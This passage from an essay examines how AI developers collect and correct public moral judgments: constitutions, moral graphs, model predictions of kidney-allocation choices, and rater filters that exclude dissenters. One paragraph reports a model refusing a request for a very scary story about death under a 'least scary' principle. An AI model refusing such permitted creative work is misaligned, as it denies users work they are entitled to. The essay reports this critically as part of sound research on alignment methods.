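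They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The models did about equally well in language and maths, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin that implies they would choose it in about 53% of comparisons. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories of a bias test.

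None of these tests measured whether the public model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues' examples suggest that following a principle can also have unwanted results. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the public model refused when they asked it for a very scary story about death. People who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary may have been thinking of threats rather than ghost stories. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, which would let them notice such consequences before they vote.

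### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also criticise these vague principles. They propose moral graph elicitation, a method of interviewing people about their values and then asking which values are wiser. They tried it on 500 Americans who matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and the third question is about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

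1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what the model should consider when it answers. If the participant gives a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a choice they made themselves and what they paid attention to.
2. It summarises the answers on a "values card". A card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, tells the model to look for signs of real interest and for chances to guide people towards their passions.
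3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, such as from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity. Participants say whether the person became wiser.
4. If most of them say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second.

Value B counts as wiser than value A if someone who learned to choose by B would no longer need A, because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it with something else that matters. Klingefjord and colleagues based this definition on the work of the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. Participants decide which values are wiser, using the definition the researchers chose.

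The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best values for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links. Suppose ten people think B is wiser than A, six think C is wiser than B, and nobody has compared A with C. Counting votes would put B first, but PageRank puts C first because support for B also counts toward C. This is sensible only if people who prefer C to B and B to A would also prefer C to A, an assumption that Klingefjord and colleagues say needs more research.

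They hoped this would rank the values of people with relevant experience highest without anyone naming experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This evidence covers only one value on one question, and the value came up in just 22% of those participants' conversations. The comparison also assumes that having considered an abortion makes someone an expert on how to advise others about it, and an opponent of abortion might choose different experts.

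### What happened to one objection

About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The researchers conclude from the second figure that people whose values lost endorse the winners, but people can lose a fair vote and still think the majority is wrong.

A published transcript shows how much the interview can change a participant's answer. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After asking about her faith and her past, the chatbot gave her a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the graph is meant to produce one model for everybody.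 She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it replaced an ideological statement with a personal value. But she had made a claim about whether abortion is wrong, which the card doesn't address. A designer may have good reasons not to build her view into a chatbot, but the card fails the endorsement test because she twice refused to accept it without a condition that it leaves out.

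The stories are another weak point, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants may have been voting for a persuasive story. The researchers could test this by showing half of them the story in reverse, where someone gives up igniting curiosity and learns the importance of discipline. If most people call that a gain in wisdom too, their votes don't show which value is wiser. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and don't yet know how easily a convincing one sways people. They hadn't trained a model on the graph when they published.

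### Can models stand in for people?

Interviews take time, so developers might prefer to have a model predict what people would say if they knew the facts or had discussed the question. The kidney proposal depends on such predictions. Before trusting these predictions, we should know how well models predict people's uncorrected answers.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices between kidney patients that people had faced in earlier studies. The models usually agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim in every respect. When considerations conflicted, most models often favoured the patient that most people had rejected. These models gave more weight to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time.

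The models also showed much less disagreement than people. On 14 pairs of patients, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. When the researchers asked each model the same questions 60 times, at most about 6% of its answers went against its usual choice. Given the option to flip a coin, people used it often, but the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers reworded the option.

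This is a good reason not to replace a survey with repeated answers from one model. The model might still predict disagreement if asked to. For example, a model that always chooses patient A might correctly estimate that 60% of people would choose A. Developers who want predictions should ask the model for that estimate.

Extra training helped somewhat. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained only on these choices. When the coin flip was available, the trained models began to use it, but mostly in the wrong cases. Over 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

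Part of the reason may be that the models were shown only the two patients, not the person choosing, so they had no information about which people find a case easy and which find it hard. In a separate test, models shown a few of a person's earlier choices still failed to recover that person's preferences.

### Testing a prediction about informed people

A defender of model predictions could reply that the models disagree with people because the models are better informed. Perhaps people who knew more about transplants would also care more about years gained and less about waiting time. Researchers can test this by informing some people and seeing whether they move towards the models' answers:

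1. Record people's first verdicts, give them to the model along with the briefing, and store its predictions before anyone reads the briefing.
2. Randomly assign some people to read the briefing or discuss it, and the rest to read something unrelated.
3. Ask everyone again.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the informed people's answers, and with the simple prediction that nobody changes their mind.

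The second group shows how many answers would have changed anyway. The simple prediction that nobody changes their answer matters because a model can look accurate when most people keep their first answer. If 80% of people do, the simple prediction is right 80% of the time, and a model that scores 78% does worse.

A model can also predict the overall result correctly while being wrong about many of the individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people favour A before the briefing and the other 40 favour B. Afterwards, 25 of the 60 have switched to B and 15 of the 40 have switched to A, so the group is split 50–50. A model that predicts ten switches from A to B and none the other way gets the final split right. But if the ten people it picks all stay with A, it is right about only 50 of the 100, while predicting no change would have been right about 60. Such a model might be useful for setting a hospital's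 policy, but it would be no use for telling a surgeon what he himself would think.

Researchers should also test the model on new topics, since it might learn how people respond to one briefing about kidneys without learning anything about informed judgment in general. They should avoid studies whose published results could be in the model's training data, because the model might remember the answer.

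Passing shows only that a model can predict what people say after a particular briefing or discussion. Nobody can check its predictions of what they would say if they knew everything. Researchers could partly test this extrapolation by training the model on the judgments of people who had deliberated for an hour, then testing it on the judgments of people who had deliberated for a weekend. If its accuracy drops sharply, there is little reason to trust its predictions of what an ideal observer would say.

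## Whose views the filters remove

An attention check can remove more people from some groups than from others, even when everyone gets the same question. YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* describes an experiment in which removing a line break raised the pass rate on an attention check by about seven percentage points. YouGov wondered whether the line break made it harder to see the whole question on a small screen. People who answer on phones also tend to be younger, poorer and less educated than those who answer on computers. So if small screens are the problem, the line break makes the remaining sample older and richer.

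### Who fails attention checks

Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, measured who fails an attention check in a random sample of the German public. Halfway through a questionnaire, the text above one question told people to click on the survey's logo instead of answering. Of 4,026 people, 61% clicked it. The share was 79% when the instruction stood alone and 41% when it came near the end of four paragraphs. They also examined the effect of instead removing everyone who had spent less than 0.3 seconds per word on the page.

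| Group | Share of full sample | Share after removing people who failed the check | Share after removing fast people | Pass rate on the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 13.3% | 11.8% | 11.2% | about 54% |
| Women | 48.2% | 51.6% | 49.8% | about 65% |
| Low education | 15.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% | about 52% |
| High education | 33.2% | 35.8% | 33.1% | about 66% |

(The pass rates follow from the first two columns and the overall rate of 61%.)

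These shifts barely change most overall results. If 60% of people with little education held some view and 40% of everyone else did, removing those who failed the check would lower overall support for it from 43.1% to 42.6%.

The speed cutoff seems to have little effect on the sample's education levels, but only because two errors cancel out. Highly educated people read faster, and they made up 44% of those who passed the attention check but were removed for answering too quickly. People with little education made up 25% of those who failed the check but answered slowly enough to be kept. Comparing the sample's education levels before and after the cutoff would therefore not reveal that it removed attentive, highly educated people and kept inattentive people with little education.

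The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. In *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts*, researchers excluded 65 of 203 American undergraduates, 50 of them for failing at least one of five attention checks. The excluded students were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern, but the numbers are small, since only six of the 138 remaining students were Black. In *Surviving the screens*, Blatte and Schaffner (2026) used a US election survey with about 60,000 respondents. They looked for people who had passed the survey company's screening but supported two incompatible policies, such as always allowing abortion and banning it in all circumstances. These people were younger than the other respondents, less likely to be white and less likely to have a degree.

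Language probably also affects who passes, because an attention check is partly a reading test. Wenz, Al Baghal and Gaia, in *Language Proficiency Among Respondents*, point out that surveys usually come in only a few languages, and that non-native speakers may not use an available translation. Someone who would answer carefully in Turkish could easily miss an instruction in the fourth paragraph of a German text. Language may partly explain why so few Pakistani respondents passed the filters in the eternal-punishment survey, though carelessness could too.

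People who fail attention checks may also differ from those who pass in personality and mental health. *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology* compares 33 people who repeatedly failed attention checks with 919 who met every requirement. The two groups' scores differed on eight of ten questionnaires, including those on anxiety, ADHD and autism. But careless answers to the questionnaires would tend to pull scores towards the middle of the scale, so some of the difference may come from carelessness.

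*Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* tested checks that ask about a short practice story and found that performance was largely unrelated to people's politics and background, so unequal exclusion isn't inevitable. Researchers should test a check on different groups before using it to remove anyone. They also shouldn't assume that the people who pass are typical. *The science of attention checks*, by the survey company SurveyEngine, cites a 2016 study by Anduiza and Galais in which the people who failed resembled the general population more than the people who passed did.

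### Agreement filters

Another common way to screen raters is an agreement filter, which drops or downweights people who agree with the other raters too rarely. It needs no extra questions, and it works well when each item has a right answer, such as whether a photo contains a dog. It works less well for moral judgments and ratings of offensive language, because attentive people disagree about them.

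Suppose 1,000 raters judge 20 items, each with two possible answers. 800 raters match the majority answer 80% of the time, and 200 dissenters match it 50% of the time. The researchers drop everyone with fewer than 12 matches. About 99% of the first group pass, which leaves 792 people, and 25% of the dissenters pass, which leaves 50. The dissenters' share of the sample falls from 20% to 6%.

A fifth of the first group and all of the dissenters consider another item harmful. Filtering lowers the share of raters who call it harmful from 36% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind and everyone was paying attention.

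Someone who clicks at random also matches the majority half the time, so a random clicker and a dissenter have the same chance of passing. A rater who clicks "safe" every time without reading can do better than either. If the majority call 14 of the 20 items safe, that rater gets 14 matches and passes.

Some filters that look more sophisticated have the same flaw. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) suggests estimating a score for each item from everyone's comparisons, then checking whether a rater's choices follow those scores. It treats a negative correlation between the two as a possible sign of spam. But random clicking gives a correlation near zero. A strongly negative one suggests that the rater read the items and either mixed up the buttons or disagreed with everyone else. Researchers should find out which before removing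 the rater.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on real data in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They looked for datasets that still contained answers from known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people rated the same 350 items for AI safety, and the dataset's creators labelled 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 MTurk workers about their working conditions, with 40 labelled spammers.

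Removing people makes a filter more accurate only if most of those it removes are spammers. In the safety data, filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. Beyond that, they mostly removed genuine raters. In the MTurk survey, no filter was ever more accurate than removing nobody. Fleisig and colleagues also found that removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

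Even the best setting removes only five of the 123 raters (4%), which leaves most of the spam in place. Agreement filters work best against random clicking, but most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. These results come from only two datasets, and the spam labels could be wrong, but the mechanism is simple enough that we should expect similar results elsewhere.

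*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that the usual measures of data quality make the problem worse, because the easiest way for a research team to report high agreement is to remove the people who disagree. It adds that tasks such as judging toxicity have no universal truth. The objection to agreement filters holds even if there is a correct answer about whether a joke is cruel, because agreement among raters is poor evidence of that answer when most of them have the same blind spot.

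### Asking the same people again

Researchers can separate dissenters from random clickers by repeating items. A dissenter will usually give the same answer again, while a random clicker will do so only half the time.

In the kidney surveys by Boerstler and colleagues, two answers from the same participant to a disputed pair would match about 76% of the time. Suppose the researchers show all 20 items twice and keep everyone whose two answers match on at least 13 of them. A dissenter as consistent as those participants would have a 92% chance of being kept, compared with 13% for someone who clicks at random. The agreement filter gave each of them a 25% chance.

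Some honest people will still fail. Someone who gives their usual answer only 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of reaching 13 matches. Repetition also doesn't catch raters who always click "safe", so researchers still need ordinary attention checks.

### When disagreement follows group lines

In ratings of offensive language, people's answers often depend on which groups they belong to, so removing dissenters can remove some groups' views more than others'. Removing dissenters would distort the results even if they were spread evenly through the population, but it would not affect any one group more than the rest.

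*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares how members of a group and outsiders rate content that targets the group. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did. For content about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, outsiders missed harm that members saw and saw harm that members didn't about equally often. So we can't assume that losing minority raters makes a system too lenient. If most raters are straight, an agreement filter could remove gay raters who recognise friendly teasing, and the resulting system would delete gay users' jokes as toxic.

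Discarding disputed items has a similar effect to discarding people, though it seems more even-handed. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 48 that settled disagreements by simple majority and nine that threw out items on which raters disagreed. Those nine keep every rater in the sample but omit the cases where minority raters would have made a difference, so a system trained on the data can't learn from those cases.

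### Consistency tests, reflection tests and lists of biases

Consistency tests favour people with simple views. Someone who cares only about years of life has an easy choice whenever two kidney patients differ by ten years, and gives the same answer every time, but someone who also cares about waiting time and dependants may find the same patients nearly equal and change their answer. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the people with the most stable answers relied on few features. A researcher who kept only those people would get consistent data in which hardly anyone weighs several values, and might conclude that the public wants a simple rule.

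These tests also penalise people who notice a difference the designer missed. For example, one of two "equivalent" patients may be a prisoner who couldn't have sought treatment earlier.

Asking people whether they meant both answers is a sensible precaution, but it isn't always informative. In the election survey, some people said they wanted to both increase and decrease spending on police. Blatte and Schaffner asked 546 of them whether they had intended this, and 53% said yes. About half would also have said yes if they had all answered the follow-up at random, so the result is weak evidence against excluding them. An open question, such as "What would you like to happen to police spending?", would be harder to answer without paying attention.

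People with more schooling tend to do better on tests of reflection or understanding. Rettig and Blom note that comprehension depends partly on education, so researchers who exclude people for misunderstanding a text may lose respondents who read it attentively. High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test are also more willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several. Suppose half the sample scores high, and 60% of them accept the sacrifice, compared with 40% of the rest. Keeping only the high scorers would turn an even split into a 60% majority for sacrifice, and so affect when an AI system may let someone die.

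A list of biases can exclude a moral or religious view by classifying it as an error. Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for judging a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. A respondent may think, on religious grounds, that switching off a patient's ventilator is killing but that declining to connect it is not. A designer who believes that only outcomes matter would attribute this judgment to omission bias and correct it, but the respondent would say that the difference between killing and letting die is what matters morally. A respondent brought up to put elders first may favour the older of two patients, and a filter that treats age as a bias would remove that preference as prejudice.

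A designer could use such a list to remove opponents' views on purpose, but the more common danger is probably a sincere designer who has never met anyone who holds a view it removes. Showing the list to people from different religious and political backgrounds before using it would help. They will disagree about some entries. Those are moral disagreements, and the researchers shouldn't call either side biased.

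### Some minority views are mistakes

Keeping every answer would be an overreaction, because some minority answers are wrong. Some raters, for example, call a slur harmless because they have never come across the word. Researchers can explain what the word means and ask again, which is better than trusting the first answer or removing the rater.

Being outnumbered is sometimes good evidence that you have made a mistake. If 95 people with the same information as you each thought about a question separately and reached the opposite answer, you should wonder what you missed. But the number matters much less if the 95 all learned the same prejudice, or if you have experience that they lack, and an agreement filter doesn't distinguish between these situations.

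Leaving noise in the data also harms minorities, because a few careless respondents can distort the results for a small group. In the 2022 election survey, 839 respondents said they were transgender, and 240 of them (29%) had contradicted themselves on policing or abortion, about three times the rate in the whole sample. Blatte and Schaffner think some of these people ticked the wrong box when asked whether they were transgender.

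The other 599 never contradicted themselves. If transgender people contradict themselves about as often as everyone else, roughly 10% of the time, then about 65 of those who did would be transgender. By this rough estimate, the remaining 175 or so would not be. That estimate is probably too high, since young people contradict themselves more often and transgender respondents may be younger than average.

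Removing the people who had contradicted themselves raised Biden's lead over Trump from 59 points to 69 among respondents who said they were transgender and had voted, but it barely changed the national estimates. A researcher who refuses to screen anyone, out of concern for minorities, may therefore report other people's answers as transgender people's. But deleting all 240 would also remove perhaps 65 transgender people, including some who really did vote for Trump.

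### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the results with and without the excluded respondents, along with who was excluded and why. This lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the filter, though it doesn't correct for the filter's effects. It also requires researchers to keep the answers they exclude, and Fleisig and colleagues found that few do.

Researchers can also reweight the sample after excluding people. This works if the remaining members of a group resemble the excluded ones, but after an agreement filter they usually don't. Suppose that, of the 200 dissenters in the earlier example, 100 match the majority 60% of the time and 100 match it 40% of the time. About 60 of the first hundred pass the filter, but only six of the second. Reweighting can bring dissenters back up to a fifth of the sample, but about nine in ten of them will now be people who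 disagree with the majority less often. Researchers would also have to know who the dissenters were, and demographic forms don't record that.

Reweighting can also amplify noise, because the groups that are hardest to recruit get the largest weights and contain more inattentive people. In the 2020 election survey, people who contradicted themselves on both policing and abortion had an average weight of 1.38, compared with 0.98 for people who never did. Researchers should therefore screen before they reweight, using a check that doesn't disproportionately exclude those groups.

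Reporting each group's answers separately keeps the majority's answers from hiding a minority's, but it needs a lot of data. A group that makes up 2% of 1,000 raters has 20 members, so a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. Researchers often don't know which raters belong to which group. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* had no information about their raters' backgrounds, and only three included anything about politics. Collecting that information puts raters' privacy at risk, particularly when it concerns sexuality or religion.

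Views also vary within groups. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the communities they target, stresses that attitudes to these words differ within each community. A single figure for gay raters would hide this variation, just as a single figure for all raters hides what gay raters think. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It predicts toxicity ratings from the rater's group, the targeted group and the content together, and one version models disagreement within groups as well as between them.

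A more ambitious approach is to estimate how noisy each person is while also estimating what their group thinks. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, assume that each group has one answer to each item. A rater either gives that answer or falls back on a personal habit, such as always clicking "safe":

**probability of an answer = r × (1 if it is the group's answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − r) × how often the rater's habit produces it**

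Here r is the rater's reliability. If r is 0.9 and the rater's habit is to click at random between two options, they will give their group's answer 95% of the time. The model adjusts the reliabilities and the group answers together until they best fit the data. A dissenter whose answers match their own group's then counts as reliable, however rarely they agree with the majority.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, 80% of them from a majority group and 20% from a minority. Older models got worse at recovering the minority's answers as the two groups disagreed more, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability also correlated better with the truth, at 0.81 compared with 0.58 for the most similar older model. But the simulation assumed, as NUTMEG does, that every group has one true answer. With real ratings, NUTMEG improved predictions of what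 people find polite but made no significant difference for what they find offensive, apparently because views on offensiveness didn't divide along the recorded demographic lines.

Small groups also still require many ratings per item. In the simulation, five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%. And this model still treats someone who dissents from their own group as noise, just as the older models treated the whole group.

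Repeated items avoid that problem, since they compare each person only with themselves, but they leave researchers with fewer people for the same budget. With 20,000 answers, researchers can ask 1,000 people 20 questions each, or ask 500 people the same 20 questions twice. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* describes the same tradeoff for its spam checks, which work better when each rater does more comparisons, though the set of raters is then less diverse. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a few items for everyone, then repeat more for the people whom an agreement filter would have removed. Researchers would then remove nobody just for disagreeing, and would spend the extra money on the people they are least sure about.

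Finally, researchers can keep the dissent in what the system tells its users. Software that advises a surgeon could report that most people would give the kidney to patient A, but that a steady minority would choose B because B has waited longer. This preserves much more than an average does, but it is less useful for a system that has to act, such as one that either deletes a post or leaves it up. *The Consensus Trap* points to a method called jury learning, which simulates how a jury would judge the post. Designers choose the jury's make-up, which makes explicit whose views count but still leaves that decision to them.

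Someone also has to decide which minority views a system should present to its users. If 2% of careful respondents approve of torturing prisoners for fun, repeating the question will confirm that they mean it. A designer can refuse to build that view into an AI system or to offer it to users as one option among several. The reason should be that the view is wrong, and the dataset should still record that some people hold it.

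## When the designers' theory replaces the data

Designers who exclude the view that torturing prisoners for fun is acceptable rely on their own moral convictions, and few people would object. But most corrections rely on some moral assumptions, and if designers make enough corrections, the dataset will reflect only the designers' views. The table orders the corrections roughly by how much moral theory they need.

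| Correction | What designers have to assume |
|---|---|
| Drop random clicks | Answering without reading isn't making a moral judgment |
| Remove effects of order and wording | All the versions describe the same choice |
| Supply missing facts | These facts matter to the choice, and the omitted ones don't |
| Ask people to reconcile two verdicts | The two cases are alike in every way that matters |
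| Remove features that a respondent rejects but uses | What people say in general has more authority than what they choose |
| Remove features that designers or the majority reject | Respondents who think the feature matters are wrong |
| Remove verdicts with a suspect origin | Verdicts with this origin are unreliable |
| Discard every verdict that rival theories reject | The theories are better evidence than any number of people |

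When researchers remove a feature because most respondents reject it, the judgments of those who disagree no longer count. Under Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice, the majority's judgments may not count either, because researchers would exclude any preference that is unacceptable under all or most reasonable theories, whatever the survey results.

### How a filter destroys evidence

Suppose a moral question has a right answer and people are moderately good at finding it. Each person answers "A" with probability 0.7 if A is right and 0.3 if A is wrong. An "A" answer is then 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely if A is right as if it is wrong. This ratio measures how strongly one "A" answer supports A.

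Now suppose the designers' theory implies A. They put disagreement down to bias, and drop a share d of the "not A" answers. For every 100 respondents, about 70 "A" answers and 30(1 − d) "not A" answers remain if A is right, compared with 30 and 70(1 − d) if A is wrong. Dividing the share of "A" among the remaining answers in the first case by the share in the second gives:

**strength of a surviving "A" = (0.7 / 0.3) × (1 − 0.7d) / (1 − 0.3d)**

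| Share of "not A" answers dropped | Strength of a surviving "A" | Surviving answers that are "A" if A is right | Surviving answers that are "A" if A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 82% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 96% | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

When d = 1, everyone left in the data says "A" whether or not A is right, so their answers are not evidence for or against A. Designers who were 95% sure of A before the survey should still be 95% sure afterwards. If they treat the unanimous result as further support, they count their own theory twice.

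A filter that leaves some dissent can mislead readers even more, because the result looks like a real survey. Suppose A is wrong, and 30 of 100 people answer "A" and 70 answer "not A". The designers drop 63 of the 70 and publish the rest, so 81% of the published answers are "A". A reader who doesn't know about the filter would calculate odds of nearly 300 million to one in favour of A. A reader who knows that the designers dropped 90% of "not A" answers would calculate odds of nearly 300 to one against it. (The odds are so extreme because the example assumes that people make mistakes independently. Shared prejudices would bring both figures much closer to even.)

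If the designers also publish that they dropped 63 "not A" answers, readers can put them back. The filter then cancels out of the calculation. The chance that it would drop those 63 answers and keep the other seven is the same whether A is right or wrong, because it chose among the "not A" answers at random. This leaves:

**overall ratio = (0.7 / 0.3)^(all "A" answers − all "not A" answers)**

Each "A" again favours A by a factor of 2.33. Readers need to know how many answers the designers dropped and which ones. If they knew only that 63 were missing, the original split could have been anything from 30–70 to 93–7.

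Screening can also strengthen the evidence. The original 70% and 30% would arise if a fifth of respondents clicked at random and the rest chose the right answer 75% of the time. Removing all the random clickers would raise the strength of each "A" from 2.33 to 3. This filter helps because, unlike the designers' filter, it selects people by whether they read the question and not by what they answered.

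Voting theorists usually require a fairness condition called anonymity, which Conitzer and colleagues define as the result staying the same if two voters swap ballots. This condition wouldn't rule out the designers' filter, which is equally likely to drop a "not A" answer whoever gave it. But the filter isn't neutral between the options. Designers can test for neutrality by reversing every answer in a copy of the data and running the corrections again. If the result doesn't reverse too, the corrections favour one side. Designers may have a good moral reason to favour a side, but they should then say openly that favouring it is a rule they chose.

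### Whose standards, and which values?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would deny that they are imposing a theory, because people already agree that ignorance, confusion and bias are faults. They acknowledge that opponents will accuse each other of these faults, and they propose to settle such disputes by predicting what each side would say if it were free of these faults.

Predicting what someone would say without bias could work when the two sides disagree about facts. But the prediction requires deciding what counts as bias, for example whether penalizing heavy drinking does. The researchers would have to settle the moral dispute before making the prediction that was meant to settle it.

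Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values behind people's behaviour correspond to anything real, whether corrections could remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse corrections to discard inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open. The 63 dropped answers suggest that such abuse would be easy, and hard to detect from the published data alone.

Researchers can't find people's true values by estimating values and errors together and choosing the simplest combination that explains people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that a preference for simple models can't separate sensible explanations from absurd ones that fit equally well. One such absurd explanation is that people are trying to get what they want least.

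We can extend the kidney proposal's scoring formula by multiplying the gap between the two patients' scores by β, which measures how reliably a person chooses what they value. If β is 1 and a respondent values giving the kidney to patient A by 0.5 points more, they will choose A 62% of the time. The result is the same if β is −1 and they value giving it to B by 0.5 points more. Nobody believes the second explanation, but we can't rule it out by collecting more choices, because both explanations predict the same ones.

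If a respondent's choices imply a penalty of 0.4 points for heavy drinking, researchers can't tell from those choices alone how much of the penalty is a value and how much is bias. They have to add an assumption, such as that people's views are more trustworthy after they have seen both wordings of a question. This is sensible, but they didn't learn it from the choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid some of this by having the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, then aligning the system with those standards. Patients, staff and the public could then agree on a rule about drinking without deciding whether anyone's dislike of drinkers is a bias. But prejudiced people can negotiate a prejudiced rule, so someone may still want to correct it.

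### Why idealize?

In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questions whether philosophers who hold that our attitudes make things valuable have any reason to count only the attitudes we would have under ideal conditions. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and we wouldn't have that reason to check the batteries. Likewise, if people's attitudes determine what is valuable, we can't justify correcting those attitudes by saying that it makes them more accurate. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a later paper in the dispute, objects that the philosophers Enoch challenges rarely count all of our actual responses.

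Designers who think moral truth is independent of our attitudes can justify correcting people's judgments as a way to make them more accurate. They still need grounds for thinking that a particular correction brings people closer to the truth, which they can't check directly. Designers who only want to know what a person values can't appeal to an independent truth, so they need another answer to Enoch's question of why judgments should be corrected at all.

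Designers have a good justification for correcting factual mistakes. Suppose someone chooses patient A because they want to help whoever has no other hope, and they don't know that A's sister has offered a kidney. Telling them about the offer serves an aim they already have. This justification is weaker for corrections that make people impartial, because a respondent who favours parents and doesn't mind being partial has no aim that the correction would serve.

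Designers who have a reason to idealize still have to choose how to do it. Suppose a respondent is unsure whether ex-offenders should get donor kidneys. If she reads interviews with victims first, the ex-offenders' accounts later strike her as excuses. If she reads the ex-offenders' accounts first, she later sees the victims' anger as understandable but irrelevant to medical care. She ends up knowing the same facts either way, but the order in which she learns them changes her view.

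Giving her more information won't determine which is her real view, because she has all the information in both cases. She could choose the reading order herself, but she may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about ex-offenders. Asking what a better-informed version of her would recommend doesn't help either, because there are two such versions, and each would probably recommend the reading order that produced it.

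When a person's moral verdict depends on what she reads first, no idealization of her judgment has special authority, and designers who pick one are choosing her view for her. Not every correction is arbitrary, though, because designers would have much better grounds for treating a verdict as hers if she reached it whatever she read first.

### Purified preferences in economics

Economists have had a similar dispute about consumers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises a method called preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly.

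In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with a mug or with money, so the difference seems irrational, but that doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they decided late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of the decision seems a poor reason to choose differently, but that doesn't show whether an apple or a Mars bar is the better choice.

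Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent inside a psychological shell. Economists blame mistakes on the shell and credit the agent with consistent preferences, without explaining the agent's psychology. Designers who talk about what a respondent "really" thinks of drinkers may be making the same assumption.

Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest one. Calling this a mistake is reasonable because everyone presumably wants to pay less for the same thing, and prices rank the tariffs objectively. Correcting a respondent who misread two patients' waiting times is similar. But there is no comparable way to rank views about how much waiting time should count.

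*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs no inner agent if it relies on structural rationality. This is a good reply to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't explain which attitude to change. A student's attitudes would fit together whether she valued the mug at $7.12 in both situations or at $3.12 in both.

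*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies the competing approaches by how they infer what is good for people. Some rely on consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices determine what is good for them. Others rely on the principle that what is good for someone doesn't change with the context. When people's choices change with the context, economists can't fully respect both principles. Survey designers face the same conflict when a respondent's verdict changes with the wording, and they can't tell from the verdicts alone which principle to give up.

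Calling a choice a mistake also makes it easier to justify overriding it. Infante and colleagues give the contrasting example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right to do so, even though the child's wish for chocolate isn't a mistake. Designers who override a respondent's settled view should likewise admit that they are overriding it, rather than calling the change a correction.

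### Discarding verdicts because of their origin

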